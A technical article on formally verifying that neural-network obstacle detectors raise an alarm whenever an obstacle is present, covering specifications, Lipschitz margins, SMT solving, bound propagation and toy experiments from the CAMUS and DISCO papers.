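# Formal safety properties for obstacle detection networks: proving that an obstacle in view forces an alarm

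## What would it mean to prove that a network never misses an obstacle?

An obstacle detection network is a neural network that takes an image from a camera or another sensor and computes a single number, called the score. A score above 0 raises an alarm, and a score below 0 indicates a clear path. (Some detectors have two outputs, one for "obstacle" and one for "clear"; the score is then the difference between them.) The network misses an obstacle if it gives a negative score to an image that contains one, which may let a vehicle drive into a person. It raises a false alarm if it gives a positive score to an image of a clear path, which makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily.

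Engineers usually estimate how often these errors happen by running the network on test images. Formal verification instead tries to prove mathematically that a given kind of error cannot happen for any image in a stated set. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces this goal to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short program for computing factorials always finishes and always returns the right number.

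### The detector as a function

Training sets the network's internal numbers, which stay fixed afterward. The trained detector is therefore a mathematical function f that takes an image x and returns a score f(x). The image is a list of numbers. For example, researchers often test their methods on images of handwritten digits that measure 28 by 28 pixels, so x is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1.

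The function works in layers. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's values by fixed weights, sums the results and adds a constant. It then applies an activation function, very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The last layer normally omits the ReLU, because with it the score could never be negative.

A plain ReLU network uses only weighted sums, constants and ReLUs, which makes proofs easier. For any fixed pattern of units switched on and off, f is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ such patterns, which is finite but far too many to check one at a time.

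### Preconditions and postconditions

A property of f has two parts. The precondition P picks out a set of inputs, the input region. The postcondition Q states what must hold for the output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the two together as

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

A counterexample is an x that satisfies P while f(x) violates Q. One is enough to sink the property.

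The smallest network in Albarghouthi's book has one input and computes max(0, 2x + 1). Suppose the precondition is 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the postcondition is that the output is at least 1. If x is at least 0, then 2x + 1 is at least 1, and the ReLU doesn't change it. This short proof covers infinitely many inputs. If the postcondition were instead that the output is at most 2.5, x = 1 would be a counterexample, because it gives an output of 3.

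Ideally, the precondition for an obstacle detector would be "x shows an obstacle in the danger zone", where the danger zone is the part of the image in which an obstacle must raise the alarm. The postcondition is f(x) > 0. Together they form the presence property. The absence property requires f(x) < 0 for every image with no obstacle in the danger zone. A detector needs both properties, because a network that returns 1 for every image satisfies the presence property.

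### What testing leaves open

With 256 brightness levels per pixel, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ different greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. A test set can cover only a tiny fraction of them, so testing can give only statistical evidence. If a detector catches the obstacle in each of a million independently drawn test images, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about three in a million images *drawn the same way*. A camera running at 30 frames a second captures a million frames in a little over nine hours.

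The weak spot is the condition that images are drawn the same way. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) describes a fatal crash in which a partly self-driving car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky, a combination few people would have thought to include in a test.

Deliberately searching for failures works better than sampling at random, and there are good algorithms for it. Like random sampling, though, a search that finds no counterexample does not show that the property holds, a point Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) stress in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*.

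### Verifiers, and how far to trust them

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and either proves the property for the whole input region, finds a counterexample, or reaches no conclusion. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, label these results "true", "false" and "unknown". They call a verifier sound if every property for which it returns "true" is true, and complete if it returns "true" for every true property.

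Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A program that searches for counterexamples and returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete, as Szász and colleagues point out, but its "true" is very weak evidence that the property holds. Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound verifier can certify a network that misses obstacles, while an incomplete one wastes an engineer's time. Achieving both is computationally hard. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a sound and complete tool will probably run out of time on some problems.

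A program that implements a sound method can also give wrong results. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list eight of the 13 competing tools with at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. The winner had one, and an early version of a new tool had 955. The benchmark *SoundnessBench* (2024) was built to expose such errors. Its 26 networks have 206 planted counterexamples that the usual searches are unlikely to find, so a tool is certainly wrong if it returns a proof for a case that has one.

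The theorem also assumes that f is computed with exact real numbers, whereas a chip rounds, so its result depends on the precision and the order of the operations. In single-precision arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0. Szász and colleagues deliberately built networks that behave well in theory but badly in one computing environment, and these misled every verifier they tried. For a detector trained without such tampering, the problem is presumably smaller and mostly limited to scores very close to 0.

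### Proofs around one photograph

Most verification work on images proves something much narrower than the presence property. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, start from the difficulty that image classification has no formal specification in the usual sense, since the ideal is to match the label a human would assign. They therefore define safety for one decision at a time, in a region around one image. In the most common version of this idea, the precondition is closeness to a photograph x₀, pixel by pixel:

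for all x: if every pixel of x is within ε of the same pixel of x₀, then f(x) has the same sign as f(x₀).

This property is called local robustness. It is useful because nobody has to define an obstacle. A person has already labelled x₀ as containing an obstacle, and if ε is small enough, no change of that size could remove it from the picture.

The values of ε are small. One network in the 2026 competition correctly labels 83.54% of the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. With ε = 2/255, each colour value may shift by up to two steps out of 255. The winning verifier proved that the label was correct and that no such shift could change it for 66.04% of the pictures. It ran out of time on another 6.58%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture.

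Each of these proofs applies only to a region around one photograph. If the obstacle moves sideways by a few pixels, the pixels along its edge can change by far more than 2/255, which puts the new image outside the region. Allowing the camera to move has not extended the coverage much so far. MetaRoom, a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, covers camera shifts on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. Local robustness also doesn't guarantee correct answers, since a network that returns −1 for every image is locally robust around every photograph but misses every obstacle.

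Robustness everywhere would require a detector to give the same sign to any two images within ε of each other, which no useful detector can do. If an image with a pedestrian fades gradually into one without, the sign has to flip at some point, and the images just before and after the flip are almost identical. Katz and colleagues tried a looser version, which only limits how far the outputs for two nearby inputs may differ, and could prove it only for small networks.

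### ACAS Xu, where the inputs have names

Researchers have proved something close to "never misses an obstacle" for one well-studied family of networks, developed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers first built it as a lookup table of more than 2 GB, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware, so they explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), its angle θ, its heading ψ relative to one's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs score five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to strong turns left or right. Unlike an obstacle detector, the system chooses the output with the lowest score.

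Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. The third is that if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict". The whole precondition reads

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960,

in feet, radians and feet per second. The postcondition is that the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five. Their program proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applies, in just under eight hours altogether. An earlier certification effort had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, which they considered insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour between the tested points.

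The theorem is narrow. At those speeds, two aircraft 1,800 feet apart meet in less than a second, so a guaranteed alarm does not guarantee that they can avoid a collision. But the theorem covers every encounter in the region, and it can be stated in a few inequalities.

Choosing the right inequalities still took judgement. Another of the ten properties said that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 networks, but the researchers concluded that the networks were fine and the property was too strict, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when that was a turn. Albarghouthi is among those who think specification is harder than verification, and the history of ACAS Xu supports that view. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never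 finished. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three tools settled all 186 standard ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving the property in 139 and finding a violation in 47.

If a camera image replaces the five inputs, no single input gives the distance to the intruder, even when the intruder is in plain view. A pixel value between 0.3 and 0.5 could belong to a coat, a kerb or a cloud, and the same coat a metre further along occupies different pixels. Girard-Satabin and colleagues observe that ACAS Xu bypasses perception because other equipment has already worked out where the intruder is. They argue that there is no exact characterisation of a pedestrian in a photograph, let alone one that allows for weather, light and camera angle. Any grid of numbers in the right range is technically an image, but few of these grids make sense, and nobody can write down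 which. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the common workaround, which is to use small regions around each training image in place of "all realistic images", but this leads back to local robustness.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues argue, roughly, that the problem is circular. A formula that picked out exactly the images with a pedestrian in them would already be a perfect pedestrian detector, so there would be no need to train a network. I think this is the most serious objection to attempting such a proof.

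But it overlooks that a formula can define a set of images without giving a practical way to tell whether a given image belongs to it, and that a proof needs only the definition.

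## How is the property written as a formula over images?

The simplest workable definition makes an obstacle a white pixel. Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues (2021), in *DISCO Verification*, used it for small black-and-white images whose lower half is the danger zone. They checked two properties of a network with a single output:

1. If at least one pixel in the lower half is white, the output is above 0.
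2. If no pixel in the lower half is white, the output is below 0.

These are the presence and absence properties for a toy world. White pixels in the upper half are obstacles too, but the vehicle can ignore them. If X₊ is the set of images with a white pixel in the danger zone and X₋ is the set of all the others, the two properties are

for all x in X₊: f(x) > 0

for all x in X₋: f(x) < 0.

A two-line program could do this detector's job without any training. The toy example is still useful because most of the difficulties in writing its formulas also arise with real images.

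### A detector for nine pixels

In a small example, images have 3 by 3 pixels, each black (0) or white (1), and the bottom row, with pixels a, b and c, is the danger zone. There are 2⁹ = 512 such images. The bottom row is entirely black in 64 of them, one for each pattern of the six upper pixels. The other 448 have an obstacle in the danger zone.

Both properties are needed here too. A network that always returns 1 satisfies the presence property and even classifies 87.5% of the 512 images correctly. One that always returns −1 satisfies the absence property but misses the obstacle in all 448 images that have one.

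Girard-Satabin and colleagues call a network that satisfies both properties "perfect" for every image their generator can produce. They also note that a counterexample showing a missed obstacle can be used in the next round of training, while one showing a false alarm helps designers make the detector less of a nuisance.

For the nine-pixel images, this network satisfies both properties:

f(x) = 1/2 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

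If the bottom row is black, the ReLU receives 1 and the score is −1/2. If one pixel in that row is white, the ReLU receives 0, and if two or three are white, it receives a negative number. In both cases it outputs 0 and the score is 1/2. The six upper pixels have a weight of 0.

The score is therefore at least 1/2 away from zero on all 512 images. This distance is the margin, m. A specification can include a margin by requiring f(x) ≥ m on X₊ and f(x) ≤ −m on X₋. An error smaller than m in computing the score then cannot change its sign.

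### An "or" makes several boxes

Verifiers work most easily on a box, a set of images in which each pixel has its own lower and upper limit, regardless of the other pixels. The region for the absence property is a box because a, b and c are all 0 and the upper pixels can take any value.

The region for the presence property is not, because "at least one white pixel" is an "or":

a = 1 or b = 1 or c = 1.

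In the smallest box that contains all of these images, a, b and c each range from 0 to 1. The box therefore also contains the images with a black bottom row, for which an alarm would be false. No detector could satisfy the absence property and also raise an alarm on every image in the box.

The solution is to split the region into boxes. Requiring an alarm whenever a = 1 or b = 1 or c = 1 is equivalent to requiring one whenever a = 1, whenever b = 1 and whenever c = 1. Each of the conditions a = 1, b = 1 and c = 1 describes a box of 256 images. The boxes overlap, so together they contain 448 images rather than 768, and a verifier checks some images more than once, which is harmless. There is one box per pixel in the danger zone, so the lower half of a 28-by-28 image needs only 392.

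The requirement that every pixel is either 0 or 1 also contains an "or", and this one takes much more computation to handle. It applies to each pixel separately, so the alternatives multiply, and splitting them all up would mean checking the 512 images one by one. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the usual shortcut, which is to allow any value between 0 and 1. A proof for this larger region still covers the original images, but a counterexample may be a grey image that can never occur, with pixel values such as 0.97.

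In the nine-pixel example, the shortcut does not change the score. If a = 1 and every other pixel is between 0 and 1, then 1 − a − b − c is at most 0 and the score is still 1/2.

### Asking for a counterexample

The verification community has a common language for such problems, VNN-LIB. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give it a formal grammar and meaning. A query in this language asks whether some input makes all the listed conditions true at once. An engineer who wants to prove the presence property therefore writes down its precondition together with the *opposite* of its postcondition:

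```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [3,3])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (or (== X[2,0] 1.0) (== X[2,1] 1.0) (== X[2,2] 1.0)))
(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
```

A full query also has a line for the language version and conditions that keep each pixel between 0 and 1. Indices start at 0, so X[2,0] is the left pixel of the bottom row. The word "real" lets the verifier use exact real arithmetic, although the chip that runs the network will round. If the verifier returns "unsatisfiable", no obstacle image has a score of 0 or less, which proves the property. If it returns "satisfiable", it also gives an obstacle image that the network misses.

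The negation of the property is easy to get wrong. Both versions of the CAMUS paper by Girard-Satabin and colleagues include part of a handwritten query for a network with one output for "obstacle" and one for "clear". The same inequality appears in both, stating that output 0 is greater than output 1. The 2019 version labels it as the negation of the property, but the 2020 version labels it as the property itself, with the "obstacle" output the higher of the two.

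On the later reading, the solver would search for images on which the detector works, and "unsatisfiable" would mean that the detector never works. The 2019 label is presumably correct. Even then, the query has a small gap, because an image with exactly equal outputs would not count as a counterexample.

### Margin, slope and distance

A margin means little unless we also know how sensitive the score is to the pixels. Multiplying the score by 100 raises the margin from 1/2 to 50 and makes the score 100 times as sensitive, but it changes no decisions. It is therefore more useful to ask how large the margin can be for a given sensitivity.

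Measure the distance between two images by the largest change in any one pixel, which is also how ε worked in local robustness. Suppose the score changes by at most L per unit of distance:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · dist(x, x′).

The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of f, and every ReLU network has one. The limit applies only to the score, because the verdict jumps between "obstacle" and "clear" and no finite L can bound how fast it changes. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) makes the same point about classifiers in general.

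Now let d be the distance between the two regions, meaning the distance between the closest pair of images x in X₊ and x′ in X₋. The margin requires f(x) ≥ m and f(x′) ≤ −m, so the two scores differ by at least 2m. The slope limit allows them to differ by at most L · d. Therefore

2m ≤ L · d.

This holds for any score function, regardless of how it was trained or what the images show. The idea goes back at least to von Luxburg and Bousquet's *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions* (2004), which interprets 1/L as the size of a margin. *Metric Learning via Maximizing the Lipschitz Margin Ratio* (2018) gives the same inequality for m = 1, as d ≥ 2/L.

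In the nine-pixel example, the closest obstacle image and clear image differ in one pixel, which is white in one and black in the other. So d = 1, and a margin of 1/2 requires L to be at least 1. The network above is steeper than that. Brightening a, b and c by 0.1 each can raise its score by 0.3, so its L is 3. Replacing the sum with the brightest of the three pixels gives

f(x) = max(a, b, c) − 1/2,

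which has the same margin and an L of exactly 1. (A network can compute the maximum with ReLUs, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).)

If d is above 0, some function always reaches the limit in this way. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives one, which subtracts an image's distance to X₊ from its distance to X₋ and divides the result by d. This function is at least 1 on X₊ and at most −1 on X₋, and its slope is at most 2/d. For the nine pixels it is 2 · max(a, b, c) − 1, which is twice the function above.

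So a function can mathematically have both properties, as long as the regions are apart. But the recipe uses the distance to each region, so both regions must already be defined. Training also may not find such a function, and Yang and colleagues report that the training methods of the time fell well short of what their theorem allows.

### Faint obstacles and noisy backgrounds

So far, every obstacle pixel has been fully white. Suppose instead that an obstacle can be as faint as 0.1, so that X₊ contains every image in which a, b or c is at least 0.1. The distance d falls to 0.1, and a margin of 1/2 now requires an L of at least 10. The original network fails here: if a = 0.1 and b = c = 0, its score is −0.4. A steeper version satisfies both properties:

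f(x) = 1/2 − ReLU(1 − 10(a + b + c)).

The drawback is that very faint brightness can trigger the alarm. If each of the three pixels has a brightness of 0.02, about five steps on a camera's scale of 255, the score is 0.1 and the alarm goes off. This does not violate the absence property, which covers only perfectly black bottom rows, but real cameras rarely produce those. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) describes the same effect in training data, where two very similar examples from different classes force the output of any classifier that gets both right to change steeply between them.

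A realistic absence property has to allow for some noise in clear images. Let t be the brightness of the faintest obstacle and n the strongest noise allowed. The obstacle and clear regions are then t − n apart, so a margin of 1/2 requires a slope of 1/(t − n).

| Faintest obstacle t | Strongest noise n | Distance d | Smallest possible L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
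| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | none |

### Specifications that no network can satisfy

In the last row of the table, the image with a = 0.1 and b = c = 0 belongs to both regions. Its score would have to be both above and below 0, so the specification is contradictory and no network can be trained to satisfy it.

Removing the shared images from one region isn't enough. Suppose the absence property covers only images in which a, b and c are all *below* 0.1. As a rises towards 0.1, the score must stay negative, but at 0.1 it must be positive. A ReLU network can't meet both requirements because its score is continuous.

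The same argument applies to any specification over grey images. The score must be exactly 0 for some image in the fade from a clear image to one with an obstacle. That image satisfies neither property, so the specification has to leave it undecided, outside both regions.

The argument requires brightness to vary continuously. Black-and-white images have gaps between them, which is why the nine-pixel specification could decide all 512. Images from an ordinary digital camera also have gaps, but these are only 1/255 wide, so deciding every image with a margin of 1/2 can require an L of 255.

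A verifier might not reveal the contradiction, because it checks one property at a time and returns a counterexample to whichever one the network violates. Engineers could therefore keep retraining the network without suspecting the specification. An easy precaution is to use a solver, without the network, to search for an image that meets both preconditions. This finds regions that overlap, but detecting regions that merely touch requires calculating d.

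Touching regions are easy to write by accident. In *Validation et certification (5/6)*, a set of course slides from the French research agency CEA, Lemesle (2023) has students verify a small alarm network whose inputs are a threat's distance, speed and angle. The network must raise the alarm at distances up to 0.3 and stay silent from 0.7 upwards. Between 0.3 and 0.7, it must raise the alarm if the speed is above 0.5 and the angle below 0.25.

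This leaves an undecided band 0.4 wide for slow threats but none for a fast threat at a small angle, where the alarm is required at a distance of 0.6999 and forbidden at 0.7. No ReLU network can satisfy the rules exactly as written.

Local robustness properties can have the same fault. Yang and colleagues measured the distance between the closest training images with different labels in several standard collections. For handwritten digits it was 0.737, so the image halfway between that pair is within 0.37 of both. Requiring robustness with ε = 0.4 around both images would therefore require two different labels for the halfway image. In a collection of photographed house numbers, they found the same image twice with different labels, so requiring both labels is contradictory even with ε = 0.

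Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested a digit classifier certified to keep the correct label on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Within that limit, they altered digits so that people would read them as different ones. The classifier agreed with human labellers only 12% of the time on examples altered by hand and 60% of the time on those altered by an automated method. The certificate was mathematically correct, but the regions it covered around the test images included pictures of other digits, which should not have kept the original label.

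### Who chooses the undecided images?

Tramèr and colleagues allow for undecided images by giving their ideal human labeller an extra answer, a "garbage class" for images that nobody could label. An obstacle detector needs something similar for images of ordinary things, such as an object that is very small, barely visible, or half inside the danger zone.

In the nine-pixel world, an obstacle's position, size and faintness all affect the same number, the brightness of the bottom pixel. If a white obstacle one pixel wide has slid a tenth of the way from the middle row into the bottom row, the bottom pixel has a brightness of about 0.1. An obstacle that covers only a tenth of the pixel gives the same value, and so does a faint one that fills it. A rule that counts any contact with the zone as an obstacle is therefore impossible to satisfy, because the contact can be arbitrarily small. If an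 obstacle counts only once half of it is inside the zone, and a clear image has none of it inside, then d is 0.5 and an L of 2 is enough for a margin of 1/2.

In larger images the choices differ, and they affect how hard the formula is to write. Suppose the smallest obstacle is a white block of 3 by 3 pixels in the lower half of a 28-by-28 image. The block fits in 312 positions, so the presence property covers 312 boxes of images, each with nine pixels fixed at white.

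The exact negation is much more complicated. "No such block" means that each of the 312 positions has at least one pixel that isn't white, and expanding this into separate cases gives up to 9³¹² combinations. It is far simpler to let the absence property cover only images whose danger zone is entirely black, which makes the absence region a single box again. Neither property then covers images where the danger zone contains only white specks smaller than a block.

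Real obstacles are not always brighter than their surroundings. A rule such as "the obstacle differs from the background by at least 0.1" compares pixels with one another, so it does not describe a box. VNN-LIB can still express it as an "or", with the obstacle either lighter or darker by at least 0.1. But the contrast between a white truck and a bright sky, as in the fatal crash that motivated CAMUS, may fall below any such threshold. The image would then be undecided, and a detector proven to satisfy the property could still miss the truck.

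Mathematics can show that some images must be undecided, but not which ones. Makers of industrial safety equipment have had to settle similar questions for sensors that stop a machine when a person comes too close. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for sensors that detect reflected light, IEC (2025), covers the shape of the test objects and the minimum reflectivity of materials. It also includes worked examples for devices whose smallest detectable object measures 40 to 55 mm or 55 to 200 mm, and for the tolerance zone, a strip beside the detection zone where detection is less certain.

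The general standard, IEC (2020), leaves the size and position of the detection zone in each application to the people who build the sensor into a machine. A related document on stereo cameras, IEC (2022), gives guidance on contrast but excludes moving installations and complex object classification. A pedestrian detector in a car involves both, so its developers can use the document's approach but not its numbers.

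Lowering n is a safer way to separate the two regions than raising t. Suppose a specification has t = n = 0.1. Raising t to 0.2 separates the regions but removes the guarantee for obstacles with a brightness between 0.1 and 0.2. Lowering n to 0.05 keeps the guarantee for every obstacle, but it requires a steeper network and may cause false alarms when the noise is stronger than 0.05. For a vehicle that might hit someone, it usually makes sense to exclude the undecided images from the absence property first.

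A developer whose proof fails can keep raising t until it succeeds. The proof will then be valid, but for a weaker version of the presence property. Whoever sets the thresholds should therefore do so before verification starts and publish them with the result.

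## How is the formula checked, and what was proved on toy scenes?

Once the thresholds are set, a verifier can search for an image that breaks the property. The nine-pixel detector, f(x) = 1/2 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), is small enough that a reader can follow the whole search by hand.

### One ReLU, two cases

The most direct method uses an SMT solver, a general program that decides whether any choice of numbers makes a logical formula true. These solvers have no built-in notion of a neural network, so the first step is to rewrite the detector as equations. If z is the number the ReLU receives, r the number it passes on and y the score, then

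z = 1 − a − b − c

y = 1/2 − r

(z ≥ 0 and r = z) or (z ≤ 0 and r = 0).

The third line is the ReLU, written as two cases. The engineer then adds the input region for the presence property: every pixel is between 0 and 1, and a = 1 or b = 1 or c = 1. Finally, the engineer adds y ≤ 0, the negation of the postcondition. The solver looks for numbers that satisfy all these constraints at once.

The solver can work backwards from y ≤ 0, which requires r to be at least 1/2. That rules out the second case, where r = 0. In the first case, r equals 1 − a − b − c, so a + b + c would have to be at most 1/2. But one of these pixels is 1 and the others cannot be negative, so their sum is at least 1. Neither case has a solution, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves the presence property for every image in the region.

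Leaving out a condition can produce a false counterexample. Without the lower limit of 0 on the pixels, a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0 is a valid solution with a score of −1/2, so the solver would return it even though no camera records negative brightness.

For CAMUS, Girard-Satabin and colleagues built a translator, ONNX2SMT, that reads a trained network from a standard file format and produces its equations automatically. One weight they print is −5585077/33554432. The denominator is 2²⁵, so the translation presumably preserves the stored value exactly. The user still writes the input region and the output condition.

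### Why the cases multiply

A network with 36 ReLUs has up to 2³⁶ combinations of cases, or about 69 billion. A solver can often rule out many of them in one step, as the argument above ruled out r = 0 without using any pixel values. But Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that was fast for every network could be used to solve every other NP-complete problem quickly.

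The nine-pixel detector shows why checking is difficult. For black-and-white pixels, ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 0 exactly when "a or b or c" is true. Replacing c with 1 − c changes the condition to "a or b or not c". A network that adds up many such ReLUs outputs 0 exactly when all their conditions are true, so deciding whether it can output 0 means deciding whether any set of pixel values satisfies them all. With three variables in each condition, this problem is called 3-SAT, a standard example of an NP-complete problem.

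Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark built this way, with 100 random puzzles of up to 100 variables. Its designer knows each answer in advance, so the benchmark can expose faulty verifiers. The network must also reject values between 0 and 1, which it can do with ReLUs. For example, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

### Splitting the images into linear regions

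Many combinations of cases never occur. If one ReLU is on only when a is above 0.6 and another only when a is below 0.4, no image turns both on. DISCO, a method by Girard-Satabin and colleagues, finds the combinations that do occur before it checks any property.

DISCO goes through the ReLUs one at a time, keeping a list of conditions on the input. At each ReLU, it uses a solver to check whether any input that meets those conditions can switch the ReLU on, and whether any can switch it off. If only one is possible, DISCO adds that condition to the list. If both are possible, it copies the list, adds "on" to one copy and "off" to the other, and continues with each separately. Every list that reaches the end of the network describes a region of images on which f is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant.

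The nine-pixel detector has two such regions. The score is a + b + c − 1/2 where a + b + c is at most 1, and 1/2 where the sum is at least 1. An obstacle image has a sum of at least 1, so its score is 1/2.

Within a region, the network adds no "or" to the formula, which makes each check much easier. The checks are independent and can run in parallel. The list of regions depends only on the network and the allowed range of inputs, so an engineer can use the same list for the presence and absence properties.

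The method works only if there aren't too many regions. In small networks trained to multiply numbers, Girard-Satabin and colleagues mostly found ten to a hundred times fewer regions than a known theoretical limit, but the count still seemed to grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. A few regions sometimes contained almost 70% of 10,000 random inputs. The researchers suggest that proving a property only on the regions containing the most inputs could be a reasonable compromise. This looks risky for an obstacle detector, because a rare combination such as a white truck against a bright sky could easily fall in an unchecked region.

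### Bound propagation

Bound propagation takes less computation than an exact check. It works layer by layer, computing guaranteed lower and upper limits, rather than exact ranges, for each number in the network over a whole box of images. If the lower limit of the score is above 0, every image in the box raises the alarm.

For the nine-pixel detector, it matters which box the verifier starts from:

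| Box of images | ReLU receives | ReLU outputs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel between 0 and 1 | −2 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1/2 to 1/2 |
| a = 1, other pixels between 0 and 1 | −2 to 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The first box can't prove the property, even with a better calculation, because it includes images with a black bottom row, whose actual score is −1/2. The second box proves the property for every image with a = 1. Two more queries, one with b = 1 and one with c = 1, give the same result and complete the proof.

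The limits can also be too loose when the box is right. The other detector for this toy world, max(a, b, c) − 1/2, computes the maximum in two steps:

m = a + ReLU(b − a)

f(x) = m + ReLU(c − m) − 1/2.

If b = 1, then m is always 1 and the score is always 1/2. Bound propagation gives limits of 0 and 1 for b − a, and the same limits for the output of the first ReLU. Adding a, which also lies between 0 and 1, gives limits of 0 and 2 for m. For m to be 0, pixel a would have to be black and the ReLU output would have to be 0, but when a is black the ReLU output is 1. Bound propagation doesn't account for this dependence, so it gives a lower limit of −1/2 for the score.

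Carrying formulas through the network instead of numbers preserves how the values depend on each other. Here b − a is never negative, so the ReLU passes it on unchanged. This gives m = a + (1 − a) = 1 and a score of exactly 1/2.

If the ReLU's input can be positive or negative, the verifier needs an approximation. A common one is that ReLU(z) is at least αz for any α between 0 and 1. Suppose c = 1, so that the score is m + ReLU(1 − m) − 1/2. With α = 0, the score is at least m − 1/2. This limit is valid, but it can be as low as −1/2, which is too low to prove the property. With α = 1, the score is at least m + (1 − m) − 1/2 = 1/2, which proves the property. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 and 2026 competitions, automatically adjusts values like α to tighten its limits.

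### Branch and bound

When the limits are too loose, a verifier can use branch and bound, which cuts the problem into parts and computes new limits for each. In the example with b = 1, plain bound propagation gives a lower limit of −1/2 for the score. Cutting the range of a into two halves raises the limit to 0 in both, but the proof needs a limit above 0. Cutting each half again raises it to 1/4 in all four parts, which completes the proof.

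Cutting the range of c instead would have left the lower limit at −1/2, because the lost connection was between a and the first ReLU. With hundreds of pixels, bad choices of cut can use up the entire time limit.

A verifier can also branch on a ReLU, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. An SMT solver uses the same two cases, but the verifier needs them only where its limits are inconclusive. Once it has fixed every ReLU, the limits can become exact, so the method is complete given enough time. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools were converging on bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors. The same was true in 2026.

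### Proofs for images of up to 49 pixels

The toy experiment in CAMUS used general SMT solvers. A short Python script stood in for a simulator and placed white one-pixel obstacles on black images. Girard-Satabin and colleagues trained one network for each of three image sizes. The first hidden layer had half as many units as the image had pixels, and the second had a quarter as many, both rounded down. The layers therefore had 4 and 2 units for 3-by-3 images, 12 and 6 for 5-by-5 images, and 24 and 12 for 7-by-7 images.

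They trained on 461 images at the smallest size and 500 at each of the others. They then gave four solvers up to an hour each to look for a missed obstacle:

| Image size | z3 | CVC4 | Yices | COLIBRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.04 s | 0.08 s | timeout | unknown |
| 5 × 5 | 30.2 s | 61.2 s | timeout | timeout |
| 7 × 7 | 434 s | timeout | timeout | timeout |

z3 proved at every size that the network never misses an obstacle. Yices failed even on the smallest network, which has at most 64 combinations of cases. The way the translator writes the formula may be partly responsible. It introduces each weight as an unknown and fixes its value in a separate line, so a product of a weight and a pixel looks like a product of two unknowns. The researchers accordingly used the solvers' rules for nonlinear arithmetic, which is generally harder than the linear kind.

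The DISCO experiments used linear arithmetic for the same image sizes and layer sizes. Girard-Satabin and colleagues report that plain z3 took 132 seconds on 5 by 5 images, while DISCO took 24.6 seconds, including the time to find the regions. On 7 by 7 images, plain z3 reached the 10,000-second limit, and DISCO finished in about 1,406 seconds.

In CAMUS, plain z3 needed only 434 seconds at 7 by 7, less than a third of DISCO's time. The trained networks, the formulas and possibly the computers differed between the two papers, so this doesn't show that DISCO slows z3 down. But it does show that the time can vary more than twentyfold between networks of the same shape, so a speed-up measured on one network per size is weak evidence that DISCO helps.

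DISCO also did badly on its other test problem, multiplication, with a different kind of solver, based on linear programming. For one network with seven inputs, the ordinary method took 0.05 seconds and DISCO took 244 seconds. The researchers suggest that these networks have too few regions for the splitting to be worthwhile.

Neither paper fully shows that the detectors were good. The CAMUS paper states both properties, but it gives only one set of times and describes the result as a proof that the network never misses an obstacle. A network that always raises the alarm would also pass that check. The DISCO paper lists times for its detectors but doesn't say which of the two properties they refer to or whether it held.

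### How many images did the proof cover?

The CAMUS paper says that most of the possible 5-by-5 and 7-by-7 images were in neither the training nor the test set, and takes the proof as a sign of interesting generalisation. It puts the number of possible 7-by-7 images at 19,650. That is exactly the number of images with at most three white pixels:

1 + 49 + 1,176 + 18,424 = 19,650.

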